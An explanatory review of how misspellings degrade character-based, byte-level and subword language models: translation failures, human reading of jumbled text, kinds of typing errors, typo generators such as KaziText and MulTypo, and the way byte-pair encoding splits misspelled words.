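# How character-based and subword models break on misspelled text

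## Misspellings, input units and how the damage is measured

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write, translate or classify more text. It first splits the text into units, which can be words, fragments of words, characters, or the bytes in which a computer stores characters. A spelling mistake changes those units, often far more than it changes what a person sees. Since about 2017, researchers have been measuring how much misspellings degrade the output, at first mostly in machine translation.

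*How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith, 2017) gives an example from Google Translate as it stood in February 2017. The system translated an English sentence about a restaurant bill into good German. With a few neighbouring letters swapped, the sentence began "I used my card ot purchase a meal no the mneu", which an English reader can read with little difficulty. The German began "Ich benutzte meine Karte ot Kauf eine Mahlzeit nicht die Mneu". The system left "ot" and "mneu" untranslated, but capitalised "Mneu" as if it were a German noun. It also turned the verb "purchase" into a noun and translated "no", a misspelling of "on", as "nicht", the German for "not".

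*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) describes a harsher test of the same service, run on 2 February 2018 on a German passage with the inner letters of most longer words jumbled. The English output began "After being stubbornly defiant, it is clear to kenie Rlloe". A native German speaker who had never seen the passage translated it without trouble. Neither case measures the damage, because each is a single passage that the researchers picked to make a point and ran through a commercial system of that time.

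### What the model reads

A neural network computes with numbers, so each unit of text needs its own vector, a row of numbers that training adjusts. Older systems kept one vector for every word on a fixed list. Any string not on the list, including most misspellings, got the vector of a single "unknown" symbol. When Heigold and colleagues scramble the letters inside the words of their restaurant sentence, ten words become the unknown symbol, and the sentence begins "I ? my card to ? a ? on the ?". Both "mael" (meal) and "ttaol" (total) become this symbol, so their vectors no longer distinguish them.

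Misspellings were only part of the reason to stop using whole words as input units. Names, rare words and unusual inflections were also missing from the vocabulary, and Belinkov and Bisk add that very large tables of word vectors require a lot of computation.

A *subword model* reads word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The most common way to build and apply this vocabulary is *byte-pair encoding* (BPE), which merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together. In an example from Heigold and colleagues, "used" stays whole and "purchase" splits into "purcha" and "se". The model doesn't have to learn how to assemble frequent words and can still build rare ones from fragments. But a misspelling usually changes the split.

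*Character-based models* take letters as input. Some process the whole text letter by letter, while others split it into words and build each word's vector from its letters, as the charCNN does by sliding small filters over them. A *byte-level model* takes the stored bytes as input and needs no subword vocabulary. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and "é" takes two, so character and byte inputs are nearly the same for plain English text.

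Researchers hoped that character-based models would produce similar vectors for a word and its misspelling, because the inputs are similar. "Menu" and "mneu", for example, consist of the same four letters, two of them in the same place. A list of words could not cover all the possible misspellings. Heigold and colleagues count up to *nC* forms of a word of *n* letters when at most one letter changes into any of *C* characters, and scrambling the inner letters multiplies this by a further (*n* − 2)!. For "purchase", with 8 letters and an alphabet of 26, that means up to 208 forms with one letter replaced and 720 orders of the inner letters. However, splitting a sentence into characters makes the sequence much longer, which requires more computation and makes it harder to connect words that are far apart.

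Heigold and colleagues did not think the choice of unit alone would solve the problem. They pointed out that a large enough neural network can approximate practically any mapping from input to output, so the difficulty lies more in training a model to represent all those spellings than in whether one could.

### Natural and synthetic errors

A *natural misspelling* is an error that a person made while writing. Researchers find these errors in Wikipedia edit histories, learners' essays, keystroke logs and the text that users type. A *synthetic misspelling* comes from a program that edits correct text by rule or at random, for instance by swapping two neighbouring letters. Heigold and colleagues called their choice to use only synthetic errors "clearly suboptimal", but made it because such errors are easy to produce and let the experimenter control the type and frequency of errors.

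An *injected natural misspelling* is a compromise in which a program takes a real error from a list and puts it into correct text wherever the right word occurs. Belinkov and Bisk used this method because a translation test needs a correct translation to score against, and they had no collection of naturally misspelled sentences with translations. They gathered errors from collections of corrected text and replaced every word for which they had an error, choosing at random where they had several. People made the misspellings in such a test, but the frequency is artificial, because an error that somebody made once can appear at every occurrence of the word, including in sentences where a writer might not have made it.

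A *real-word error* is a misspelling that is itself a correct word, such as "form" for "from", or the "no" for "on" that caused an error in Google Translate. The unknown symbol at least marks a gap, but a real-word error brings in the wrong word's vector with nothing to flag it. Few words can turn into another word when only their inner letters are reordered. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) found 1,372 such words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, or about 0.12% of the vocabulary.

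That figure probably understates the problem. The vocabulary has over a million entries because the researchers split the text at spaces, and some of the words that collide are very frequent: about 2.55 million sentences contain one. The count also leaves out "no" and "on", and every real-word error that involves a different letter. However, context usually shows which word was intended. A language model given the rest of the sentence, correctly spelled, picked the right word in 96.58% of cases.

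The *error rate* of a test is the share of its words or of its characters that the experimenter altered, and it matters which of the two a paper reports. If a program replaces each character with probability 10%, a six-letter word stays intact with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. An error rate of 10% in characters is therefore an error rate of about 47% in six-letter words. Heigold and colleagues give the same rule of thumb, one typo in every second word.

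### What the model met in training

The texts a model learns from are a sample from its *training distribution*. In edited prose, "receipt" may occur thousands of times and "reciept" hardly ever. *Distribution shift* occurs when the text the model handles later comes from a different process, such as people typing in a hurry. *Out-of-distribution generalisation* means performing well despite this shift.

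A *clean-trained model* is one whose developers did not deliberately add misspellings to its training text. That text may still contain errors, and Belinkov and Bisk remark that developers mostly hope the relevant ones will occur there naturally. *Noise training* means training on text with deliberately added misspellings while keeping the correct translation or label unchanged.

Noise training makes test results harder to interpret. If a model trains on swapped letters and then does well on swapped letters, the score shows that it has learned to handle swaps, because the test errors come from the same distribution as the training errors. The model may also have learned something more general about spelling, or it may have learned only the patterns of the program that generated the swaps. Only a test on errors from another source can distinguish these possibilities, and natural misspellings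 are the errors that matter in use.

### Scoring the damage

For tasks with one right answer per item, the usual measure is *accuracy*, the share of items the model gets right. An item may be a whole text, such as a review the model classifies as favourable or not, or a single word, as in morphological tagging, where the model labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical features.

Translation has no single right answer, so most of the experiments use *BLEU*, a score from 0 to 100 that compares the output with a reference translation by a person. The computation takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference (*p*₁), then the same share for sequences of two, three and four words (*p*₂ to *p*₄), and counts no sequence more often than the reference contains it. The score is

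BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

where *B* penalises short output. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if it is shorter, with *r* the length of the reference and *c* that of the output. In practice researchers add up the counts over a whole test set before they take the shares.

Suppose the reference is "the total on my receipt was wrong" and the output is "the total not my receipt was wrong". Six of seven words match, as do four of six word pairs, two of five triples and one of four four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 0.057 and its fourth root is 0.489, which gives a BLEU score of 48.9. One wrong word in seven removes more than half the points because it also breaks every longer sequence that contains it. BLEU doesn't measure meaning, so a harmless synonym in the same place would lower the score as much as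 "not" does.

The reference translates the sentence the writer intended, so the score reflects a judgement about what a translation should preserve. Heigold and colleagues argue that it should preserve the intended meaning, and they reject the view that a faithful translation turns garbled English into garbled German. Their position seems right for nearly every use, though no system can recover what the text no longer contains. If a character swap turns $10.74 into $1.074, a human translator may well get it wrong too.

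Papers report the damage as an *absolute drop*, in points, or as a *relative drop*, as a share of the score on correct text, and the two can rank models in opposite orders. If model A falls from 40 BLEU to 30 and model B from 20 to 12, A loses more points (10 against 8), but B loses a larger share of its score (40% against 25%). A weak model has few points to lose, so absolute drops can make it look more robust than it is. With accuracy, it also helps to count the errors. When a tagger that Heigold and colleagues trained on clean text went from about 95% accuracy to about 80% on misspelled text, the relative drop was about 16%, but the number of wrong tags quadrupled.

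### How well people cope

Papers on misspelled input often compare machines with human readers, and their evidence is often a text that circulated online in September 2003. Written in jumbled spelling, it claimed that "it deosn't mttaer in waht oredr the ltteers in a wrod are" as long as the first and last letters stay in place, and it attributed the claim to Cambridge University. The German passage that Google Translate failed to translate is a version of this text.

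No such Cambridge study existed. *The 'Cambridge email'*, from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, traces the idea to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham. Rawlinson found that skilled readers understood text with randomised inner letters about as well as normal text, and one fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a full page.

The meme is also easier than its own rule. Words of up to three letters can't change at all under it, and in the clause about reading "wouthit porbelm" 8 of the 15 words are intact. Many of the other words have only neighbouring letters swapped and keep roughly their sound. Matt Davis, of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, applied the same rule to sentences from BBC News and got, among others, "A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet". Few people will read that at normal speed. (The long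 word is "manslaughter".)

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much swapped letters slow reading. Thirty students read eighty sentences while a device tracked their eyes. In the altered sentences, every content word of more than four letters, about 40% of all words, had letters swapped inside it, at its end or at its beginning. Swaps inside words slowed reading least, and swaps at the beginning slowed it most. Xiong, Qiao and Legge (2019), in *Reading with letter transpositions in central and peripheral vision*, flashed sentences one word at a time to eighteen people, who read them aloud. They found the same order but larger slowdowns, which they attributed mainly to the different procedure.

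| Letters swapped | Example | Rayner and colleagues: words a minute | Slowdown | Xiong and colleagues: slowdown, central vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | problem | 255 | – | – |
| inside | probelm | 227 | 11% | 29.5% |
| at the end | problme | 189 | 26% | 37.5% |
| at the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 48.0% |

Later papers often cite the 11% slowdown. A non-final manuscript of the 2006 study gives 12%, which Xiong and colleagues repeat, but the reading speeds give (255 − 227)/255, or 11.0%, so 11% is the better figure. The bigger problem is how people use it. Belinkov and Bisk write that comprehension "only slowed by 11%", but the experiment timed reading, and the 11% slowdown comes from its mildest condition.

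Comprehension suffers least. The students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, though half of them reported not understanding a few words. In an experiment in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, young and older adults averaged 96% on such questions, and swapped letters slowed their reading without lowering their scores.

Readers have more trouble with replaced letters than with swapped ones. Rayner and colleagues cite earlier work in which reading time doubled when a similar-looking letter replaced an inner one ("pncblem"), and quadrupled when dissimilar letters replaced the beginning of the word ("fyoblem"). Comprehension also suffered in every condition but the mildest. So people's ease with swaps is a poor standard for judging a model on replaced letters. Tests of people and models also often differ in how much of the text they misspell.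 Belinkov and Bisk's swap test altered every word of four letters or more.

Most of this evidence concerns English, as Belinkov and Bisk warn, and readers' tolerance does not carry over to every language. In *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, Velan and Frost (2007) showed sentences with swapped letters to people who read both Hebrew and English, who did far worse in Hebrew. Arabic may resemble Hebrew in this respect. According to *Transposed Letter Priming Effects and Allographic Variation in Arabic*, most of the evidence that readers tolerate changes in letter order comes from European languages written in the Roman alphabet.

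## How people misspell, and how typo generators imitate them

Most of the reading experiments used swapped letters, but people make other kinds of spelling mistakes too. *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (Damerau, 1964) covers four kinds: a wrong letter, a missing letter, an extra letter and a transposition (two swapped letters). Its program treated any word missing from its dictionary as containing at most one of these mistakes. It compared the word with the dictionary again, checking for each kind of mistake in turn, and correctly identified over 95% of such errors in garbled text.

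Researchers still use the four types, usually under the names substitution, omission (or deletion), insertion and transposition. The types describe how the letters changed, not why. Someone who writes "tomorow" may have accidentally pressed the "r" key once instead of twice, or may believe that the word has a single "r". A program that drops letters at random can imitate the slip, but it has no information about which misspellings people believe are correct.

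### Why people misspell

*How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?* (Baba and Suzuki, 2012) divides spelling errors into typographical and cognitive errors, following a 1992 survey by Karen Kukich. Typographical errors come from the layout of the keyboard and the movement of the hands, while cognitive errors come from words or letters that sound alike or have similar spellings.

Typists can hit an adjacent key by mistake, but Baba and Suzuki found that they also often type a letter too early. In "puclic" for "public", for example, the final "c" has replaced the "b".

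People who spell by sound write "visable" for "visible". The German errors that Belinkov and Bisk collected include "Tud" for "Tut", which sounds the same because German speakers pronounce a final "d" as "t". People also tend to drop letters that add little to the sound, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren" or "Babysiter" for "Babysitter".

Wrong inflections have more to do with grammar. Learners of Czech write "matke" for "matce", a form of the word for "mother", because they add the ending without making the consonant change it requires. People may also leave out accents on purpose. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, note that Czech users sometimes write without accents, and that this is common in informal web text.

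Several of these causes can produce real-word errors. A German who spells "sieht" ("sees") by sound may write "zieht" ("pulls"), which is also a verb. French has many words that sound alike and differ only in silent letters. Belinkov and Bisk cite a finding that most edits in a collection of French Wikipedia edits corrected wrong accents, homophones or verb forms.

### What typists get wrong, and what they leave in the text

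The largest count of typing errors comes from *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018). About 169,000 volunteers, mostly young visitors to a typing-test website, each memorised and typed fifteen English sentences. The researchers classified the errors of 783 of them in detail, including errors that the typists corrected on the spot. The rate was 1.65% for substitutions (wrong letters), 0.80% for omissions and 0.67% for insertions, so substitutions made up 53% of the total.

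That mixture depends on who is typing. The slowest tenth of typists had a substitution rate of 3.72%, against 0.84% for the fastest tenth, while their insertion rates differed much less (0.80% and 0.50%). Earlier studies of professional typists using typewriters found insertions and omissions more common than substitutions. The classification had no category for transpositions, so any swapped letters must have been counted as substitutions, insertions or omissions. Because the participants had just read the correct spelling, the experiment provides little evidence about cognitive errors.

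Most typing slips are corrected before anyone reads them. Dhakal and colleagues found that on average 1.17% of characters were still wrong in the finished sentences. If those errors fall independently, they affect about 6% of five-letter words. Palin, Feit and colleagues measured a higher rate of 2.3% among 37,370 volunteers typing on phones and tablets (*How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*), which would affect about 11% of five-letter words.

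The errors that typists miss also differ in kind from the ones they catch. Baba and Suzuki paid people online to write about pictures and logged their keystrokes, including backspaces. From the logs they extracted 44,104 English errors and the typists' corrections. They compared these with 10,608 common misspellings from Wikipedia and a spelling website, which they used to represent the errors that typists overlook.

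Substitutions dominated the errors that typists corrected, while omissions were the most common type in the lists. Typists corrected errors at the edges of a word more often than errors inside it, so in the lists, errors of all four types tend to fall in the middle of the word. Typists often miss a letter dropped from a double pair ("tomorow") or a wrong vowel ("visable"), but they notice a wrong consonant more easily ("eazy"). They also overlook swaps between letters that look alike, as in "yoqa" for "yoga".

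The comparison is imperfect because a reference list contains each misspelling once, however often people make it, and its compiler may prefer misspellings that writers believe are correct to random slips. Baba and Suzuki also kept only pairs that differ by at most two edits, which removes the worst misspellings from both sides. The direction of the results is still plausible, because an error that its writer overlooked is likely to look or sound like the right word. Finished text given to a language model contains mostly errors of this kind, but text given to it as somebody types would also contain the errors that the writer notices and corrects.

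### The collections behind the tests

Belinkov and Bisk took their natural misspellings from different sources for each language. The French errors come from Wikipedia's edit histories. For German, they combined a small collection of Wikipedia revisions, gathered to test whether programs can detect words that don't fit their sentences, with another small collection of texts by language learners. The Czech errors come from essays by non-native speakers, which annotators corrected by hand.

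| Language | Source | Words with at least one recorded error | Errors per word | Share of test words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Wikipedia edits | 65,156 | 2.7 | 41% |
| German | Wikipedia edits and learner texts | 1,344 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Czech | learner essays | 6,036 | 2.6 | 51% |

The type of writer therefore changes with the language. If a translation system handles French errors better than Czech ones, the experiment can't show whether the cause is the language itself or the different mistakes that encyclopedia editors and language learners make.

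Belinkov and Bisk sorted about 40 of the German errors by type by hand. They attributed 34% to the sounds of the language and 32% to omitted letters. The rest were wrong verb forms, swapped letters, inserted letters, spelling variants and other errors. Later work on typo generators could easily rely too heavily on these percentages, which represent about fourteen and thirteen errors. Even for a random sample of 40, the 95% confidence interval around 34% would be roughly 19% to 49%.

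The categories also overlap. Belinkov and Bisk count "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" as a phonetic error because "tz" and "z" sound the same there, but by Damerau's types it is an omission, so letters go missing in more than 32% of the sample. The analysis does support the weaker conclusion Belinkov and Bisk draw, that their own generators do not directly produce the two most common kinds of error in the sample and that better ones will probably need some knowledge of sounds and grammar.

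The number of errors in a text varies at least as much as their kind. Náplava and colleagues list the share of tokens (words and punctuation marks) that annotators corrected in ten collections. The share is 4.7% for native students' essays in English, 5.8% for those in Czech, and 15.6% for Czech web discussions. It ranges from 6.6% to 11.7% for texts by learners of English and reaches 22.1% for texts by learners of Czech. These figures include grammar and punctuation errors, so the share of misspelled words is lower.

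### Generators that follow a fixed rule

The simplest generators apply one operation at a random place in a word. The table shows each of them applied to "noise", the word that Belinkov and Bisk use to illustrate their four generators, which are in the first four rows. The last column gives the number of different misspellings that each rule allows.

| Generator | Rule | Example | Possible results |
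|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent swap | swap two neighbouring letters, but never the first or last letter | nosie | 2 |
| Scrambled middle | reorder everything between the first and last letter | nisoe | 5 |
| Full scramble | reorder all the letters | iones | 119 |
| Neighbouring key | replace one letter with an adjacent key | noide | 10 within the same keyboard row |
| Random replacement | replace one letter with any other | noqse | 125 |
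| Insertion | add any letter at any place | noisme | 151 |
| Deletion | remove one letter | nose | 5 |

The adjacent swap and the scrambled middle leave words of up to three letters unchanged, because these words don't have two inner letters to rearrange. The full scramble and the neighbouring key apply to every word. A generator can also go through a text character by character, as in the earlier example of random replacement with probability 10%, so that long words get more errors.

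Some of these rules are too narrow to produce common typing errors. The swap generator can't turn "the" into "teh", one of the most familiar typos, because it skips words that short and never moves a word's last letter. It also can't produce an error that Baba and Suzuki found to be common among Japanese typists working in Roman letters, who swap the letters on either side of another letter, as in "kotoro" for "tokoro". In 73% of these errors the two syllables share a vowel, which suggests that the typists handle each syllable as a unit.

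Other rules are too broad. Someone who spells "noise" by sound might write "noize", but random replacement produces that form only once in 125 attempts, as often as "noqse". Brill and Moore, of Microsoft Research, describe the missing information as a probability *P*(*s* | *w*), the chance that a person who means the word *w* writes the string *s*. For the word "the", *P*(the | the) should be very high, *P*(teh | the) fairly high and *P*(hippopotamus | the) extremely low. Every typo generator contains such a set of probabilities, at least implicitly. In the swap generator, "nosie" and "niose" each have a probability of one half, and the correct spelling has a probability of zero.

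These generators produce real-word errors by accident. Deleting the "i" from "noise" leaves "nose", and replacing it with the neighbouring key "o" gives "noose". A person is unlikely to write "noose" for "noise" except by a slip, whereas natural real-word errors often swap words that sound alike or are forms of the same verb.

### KaziText: estimating errors from corrected text

Náplava and colleagues objected that earlier researchers had chosen the amount and type of errors arbitrarily. Their generator, KaziText, estimates both from grammar-correction corpora, in which annotators have marked and corrected each error. It distinguishes eight kinds of error: accents, capital letters, spelling, prefixes and suffixes, punctuation, spaces, word order, and frequent replacements of words or phrases, such as "many" for "a lot of".

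KaziText first counts how often each kind of error occurs among one group of writers, such as Czech schoolchildren or learners of English. The resulting probabilities form a *profile* of the group. To alter a new sentence, the program draws an error rate from the distribution in the profile, because in real texts some sentences have many errors and others none. The experimenter can scale this rate up or down. The program then applies each kind of error with its probability in the profile.

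KaziText's spelling component may insert, remove, replace or swap letters, so it too can turn "noise" into "nosie". It can also use the spell checker ASpell to turn a word into another existing word, such as "break" into "brake". KaziText is the only generator described here that makes these real-word errors deliberately. It can also strip the accents from a whole sentence, which imitates a writer who never types them.

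The estimates are only as representative as the corpora. Most of the annotated text comes from second-language learners, although the English and Czech data also include native speakers. Náplava and colleagues avoided hand-written rules for individual languages so that KaziText would work wherever an annotated corpus exists, and they rely mainly on the component for frequent replacements to capture language-specific errors. A profile may therefore match a group's mix of error types quite well but give little information about which words the group misspells.

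### MulTypo: imitating a typist

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, study only slips on a physical keyboard. Their generator, MulTypo, uses the keyboard layouts of twelve languages. The sentence "The noise woke my neighbours" shows how it works at an error rate of 40%.

1. MulTypo multiplies the number of words by the error rate and rounds the result. Five words at 40% make two typos.
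2. It chooses a word with probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because longer words attract more typos. For this sentence the probabilities are 16% for "The", 21% for "noise", 19% for "woke", 13% for "my" and 30% for "neighbours".
3. It chooses an operation: insertion with probability 15.25%, and replacement, deletion or transposition with 28.25% each.
4. It chooses a position in the word. The first letter has weight 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights of the letters between rise in equal steps. In "noise", this gives the "o" a probability of 17%, the "i" 22%, the "s" 28% and the "e" 33%.
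5. It checks that the edit is possible and changes the word, and otherwise tries another operation. After a successful typo it halves the word's weight and returns to the second step until it has made both typos.

A replacement swaps a letter for the one immediately to its left or right in the same keyboard row, so the "s" in "noise" can become "a" or "d". An inserted character is randomly selected according to the paper's main text, but comes from a neighbouring key according to its appendix. The paper's example, "greenm" for "green", fits the appendix's version, since "m" is next to "n" on the keyboard.

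The program can swap two adjacent letters only if a trained typist would type them with different hands, since transpositions often occur when one hand gets ahead of the other. In "noise", the right hand types "n", "o" and "i" and the left hand types "s" and "e", so the only possible swap within the word gives "nosie". The program can also swap a word's last letter with the following space, as in "de rTeile" for the German "der Teile".

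The typo generator leaves numbers unchanged, whether they are written in digits or in words. Zhao and colleagues accept slightly less realistic errors because changing a number in a mathematical problem would change the correct answer. But the generator also leaves unchanged every word that contains a number word from its list, such as "money" and "phone" (which contain "one"), "often" ("ten") and "weight" ("eight").

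The error rate is the number of typos per word. Since one word can receive two typos, the share of altered words can be somewhat lower than the error rate, particularly at high rates.

Some of MulTypo's settings fit the evidence better than others. Zhao and colleagues cite Baba and Suzuki to justify making insertions rarer than the other operations. But they give the other three equal shares, although Baba and Suzuki found that substitutions were dominant among the errors typists corrected and omissions were most common among those in the lists. The rule that spares the first letter matches errors that remain in finished text, but the extra weight on the last letter doesn't, because the errors in Baba and Suzuki's lists cluster in the middle of words. MulTypo also models slips, so it leaves out most cognitive errors. It can produce "tomorow" by deletion, but it can't produce "visable" in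 one step because "a" isn't near "i" on the keyboard.

### Do the typos look human?

For each language, Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people to judge whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. The sentences came from a translation test set and were shown in random order. The researchers altered 15 of them with MulTypo and the other 15 with a generator that uses the same four operations but ignores the keyboard layout. In each group of 15, five sentences had an error rate of 10%, five had 40% and five had 70%.

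English raters judged an average of 10.00 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, against 4.79 for the layout-blind generator. MulTypo did significantly better in eleven of the twelve languages in the paper's results table, though the text mentions only seven languages. The gap was wide in Armenian (10.20 against 4.87) and small in Tamil (6.13 against 5.07). The exception was Arabic, where MulTypo scored 6.00 and the layout-blind generator 6.60, a difference that was not significant.

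These ratings are good evidence that keyboard layout affects how a typo looks, but weaker evidence that MulTypo's output resembles real errors, because the raters saw no genuine human typos. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how close 10 out of 15 is to the score real typos would get. The heavier error rates lowered the scores, and genuine typos at a rate of 70% might not have looked natural either. In some languages, many raters were not fluent, including 9 of the 15 for Georgian.

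Even with better controls, a rater in such a test sees one altered sentence and can judge only whether the slip seems possible. To find out whether the generator makes each slip as often as people do, or misspells the same words, researchers would have to compare its output with large collections of real errors.

### Why injected errors are only half natural

Injected errors can still be unnatural, even though a person made each misspelling, because the program decides where they go and how natural an error is depends largely on where it occurs.

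Injection introduced errors more often than learners made them. It altered 40% of the German test words and 51% of the Czech ones. In the learner texts that Náplava and colleagues used, annotators corrected 16.8% of German tokens and 22.1% of Czech ones, even counting grammar and punctuation. In Brill and Moore's terms, injection gives the correct spelling of every listed word a probability of zero and divides all the probability equally among the recorded errors, so a misspelling someone made once is as likely as one that thousands of people make.

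A small collection of misspellings also puts too many errors in short words, because it covers common short words better than rare long ones. Belinkov and Bisk could replace only 25% of German words longer than four letters, compared with 40% of all German words, so short words must have received more than their share of errors. MulTypo instead makes errors more likely in longer words, because earlier studies had found that people make more typos in them.

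The program looks up one word at a time, so it doesn't use context. When French writers pick the wrong verb ending, it is often because another form sounds the same or because the subject is far from the verb, but the program injects errors without checking for such conditions. Belinkov and Bisk also limited their lists to single words, which excludes errors that span several words.

Injected errors also don't reflect the habits of a single writer. Someone who thinks "tomorow" is correct will probably write it every time, while a slip rarely repeats exactly. Injection samples an error separately each time a word occurs, so a text may contain three different misspellings of the same word, taken from three different people. In the Czech test, the errors come from learners, but they are inserted into transcripts of TED talks, which learners didn't write.

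The alternative is to collect sentences with their errors in place and have people translate them. Náplava and colleagues did this for Czech, with 2,223 sentences that users had typed into reverso.net, along with corrected versions and English translations. Such a test set preserves the errors' context, writers and frequency, but it takes far more work to produce than a list of errors, and an experimenter cannot adjust its error rate.

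| | Natural misspellings | Injected natural misspellings | Fixed-rule generators | KaziText and MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | slips, sound, grammar, habit | the same, but in another person's text | none beyond the rule | KaziText: mixture of errors in a corpus; MulTypo: slips on a keyboard |
| Position in the word | mostly the middle, after typists' own corrections | as in the collection | depends on the rule; swaps spare both ends | MulTypo: never the first letter, most often the last |
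| Edit distance in letters | often one or two, sometimes more ("Temer" for "Thema" takes three) | as in the collection | one operation, or many in a full scramble | MulTypo: one operation per typo |
| Dependence on the word | strong: sounds, double letters, endings | strong for listed words; other words stay correct | at most its length and its keys | KaziText: partly, through frequent replacements; MulTypo: length and keys |
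| Consistency within a writer | probably high for mistaken beliefs, low for slips | none | none | KaziText: error rate set for each sentence, accents sometimes missing throughout; MulTypo: none |
| Real-word errors | common among homophones and verb forms | present if listed, whatever the context | accidental | KaziText: deliberate; MulTypo: accidental |

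## What a misspelling does to a subword sequence

A program called a *tokenizer* cuts text into fragments, or *tokens*, from a subword model's vocabulary and gives the model a number for each one. The model uses this number to look up the token's vector. The number doesn't show which letters the token contains, so two tokens that differ by a single letter can have unrelated vectors. How much a misspelling changes the input therefore depends on where the tokenizer cuts the misspelled word.

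### How byte-pair encoding cuts a word

BPE began as a method for compressing data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for machine translation. The program learns its vocabulary from a large text in four steps:

1. It splits every word into characters.
2. It counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, without crossing word boundaries.
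3. It merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever the pair occurs, and adds the symbol to the vocabulary.
4. It returns to the second step until it has made as many merges as the developer chose.

Training produces an ordered list of merges. To split new text, the tokenizer breaks each word into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. In an example from Sennrich and colleagues, a tokenizer that learned its merges from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". Most current language models start from bytes instead of characters, but the procedure is the same.

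Suppose the training text contains "the" six times, "this" three times and "he" twice. The pair "t" and "h" occurs nine times and the pair "h" and "e" eight times, so the first merge creates "th". The most frequent pair is now "th" and "e", which occurs six times, so the second merge creates "the". If learning stops there, the vocabulary consists of the five individual letters plus "th" and "the".

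This tokenizer turns "the" into one token. In "teh" the "t" and the "h" are no longer adjacent, so neither merge applies and the word becomes three tokens, "t", "e" and "h". The *token-edit distance* between two sequences is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. Between "the" and "teh" it is 3, from one replacement and two insertions. Other misspellings of "the" give smaller distances. "Ths", where the writer hit a key next to "e", becomes "th" and "s", at a distance of 2. "Th", with the last letter missing, is a single token at a distance of 1, the same as if the writer had left out the whole word.

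A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, probably including pieces such as "te", so a misspelling can damage a short word less than in this example. Heigold and colleagues give the actual BPE splits for their restaurant sentence before and after scrambling, where "@@" means that the word continues in the next token.

| Word | Split | Scrambled word | Split | Token-edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
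| used | used | uesd | u@@ es@@ d | 3 |
| purchase | purcha@@ se | pchasure | p@@ cha@@ sure | 3 |
| receipt | recei@@ pt | repciet | rep@@ ci@@ et | 3 |
| menu | men@@ u | mneu | m@@ ne@@ u | 2 |
| meal | me@@ al | mael | ma@@ el | 2 |

The whole sentence grows from 48 tokens to 66. The scrambling replaces every token in the table except the "u" of "menu". The new pieces can also be misleading, since "pchasure" ends in "sure", which has a meaning unrelated to buying.

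### Character errors compared with dropped words

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this damage for five tokenizers, including WordPiece and SentencePiece, two alternatives to standard BPE. They corrupted English text with *character noise*, which replaces each character with a random one with a given probability, and *word dropout*, which deletes each word with a given probability. The table shows the token-edit distance at a rate of 10%, divided by the number of tokens in the clean text.

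| Tokenizer | Word dropout | Character noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| BPE (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| BPE (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| BPE (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

At higher rates the ratio falls towards 4, which is why Tao and colleagues summarise the difference as 4 to 10 times.

These ratios exaggerate the effect of a single typo, because the character noise rate applies to letters and the word dropout rate applies to words. In ten five-letter words, character noise replaces five letters on average, while word dropout deletes one word. Tao and colleagues also report that each replaced character changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and each deleted word changes 1.0 to 1.7, so the ratio per edit is at most 3.7 and could be as low as 1.6.

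To see how the damage affects a model's output, they tested nine *sentence-embedding models*, which turn a whole sentence into one vector so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each model's score is the correlation between its similarity ratings for pairs of sentences and people's ratings. At a damage rate of 10%, the models kept 87–89% of their clean score under word dropout and 51–63% under character noise. In a search test with damage only in the query, the models kept 92–97% under word dropout and 56–77% under character noise.

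The difference in rates matters here too, since replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words. Tao and colleagues found that the similarity score under word dropout falls roughly as e^(−1.5*ε*), where *ε* is the share of words deleted. Deleting 41% of the words should therefore leave about 54% of the score, which is within the range they measured for character noise. By this rough estimate, replacing a letter in a word harms these models about as much as deleting the word. That is much less dramatic than a factor of 4 to 10, but still poor, since most of the word's letters remain.

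Tao and colleagues point out that token damage is only part of the cause. When they compared edits with the same token-edit distance, a word edit moved the sentence's vector about three times as far as a character edit. This makes sense because deleting a word removes its meaning, while the pieces of a misspelled word may preserve some of it. It also fits the estimate above. A replaced letter changes about three times as many tokens as a deleted word, but each changed token moves the vector about a third as far.

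### Why models differ more on misspellings

Tao and colleagues mainly asked whether different models lose quality at the same rate. They divided the standard deviation of the models' retained scores by their mean and averaged the result over the noise levels. This spread was 2.2% under word dropout and 14.2% under character noise. They attribute the difference to tokenization, because deleting a word has much the same effect in every tokenizer, but different tokenizers split a misspelled word differently.

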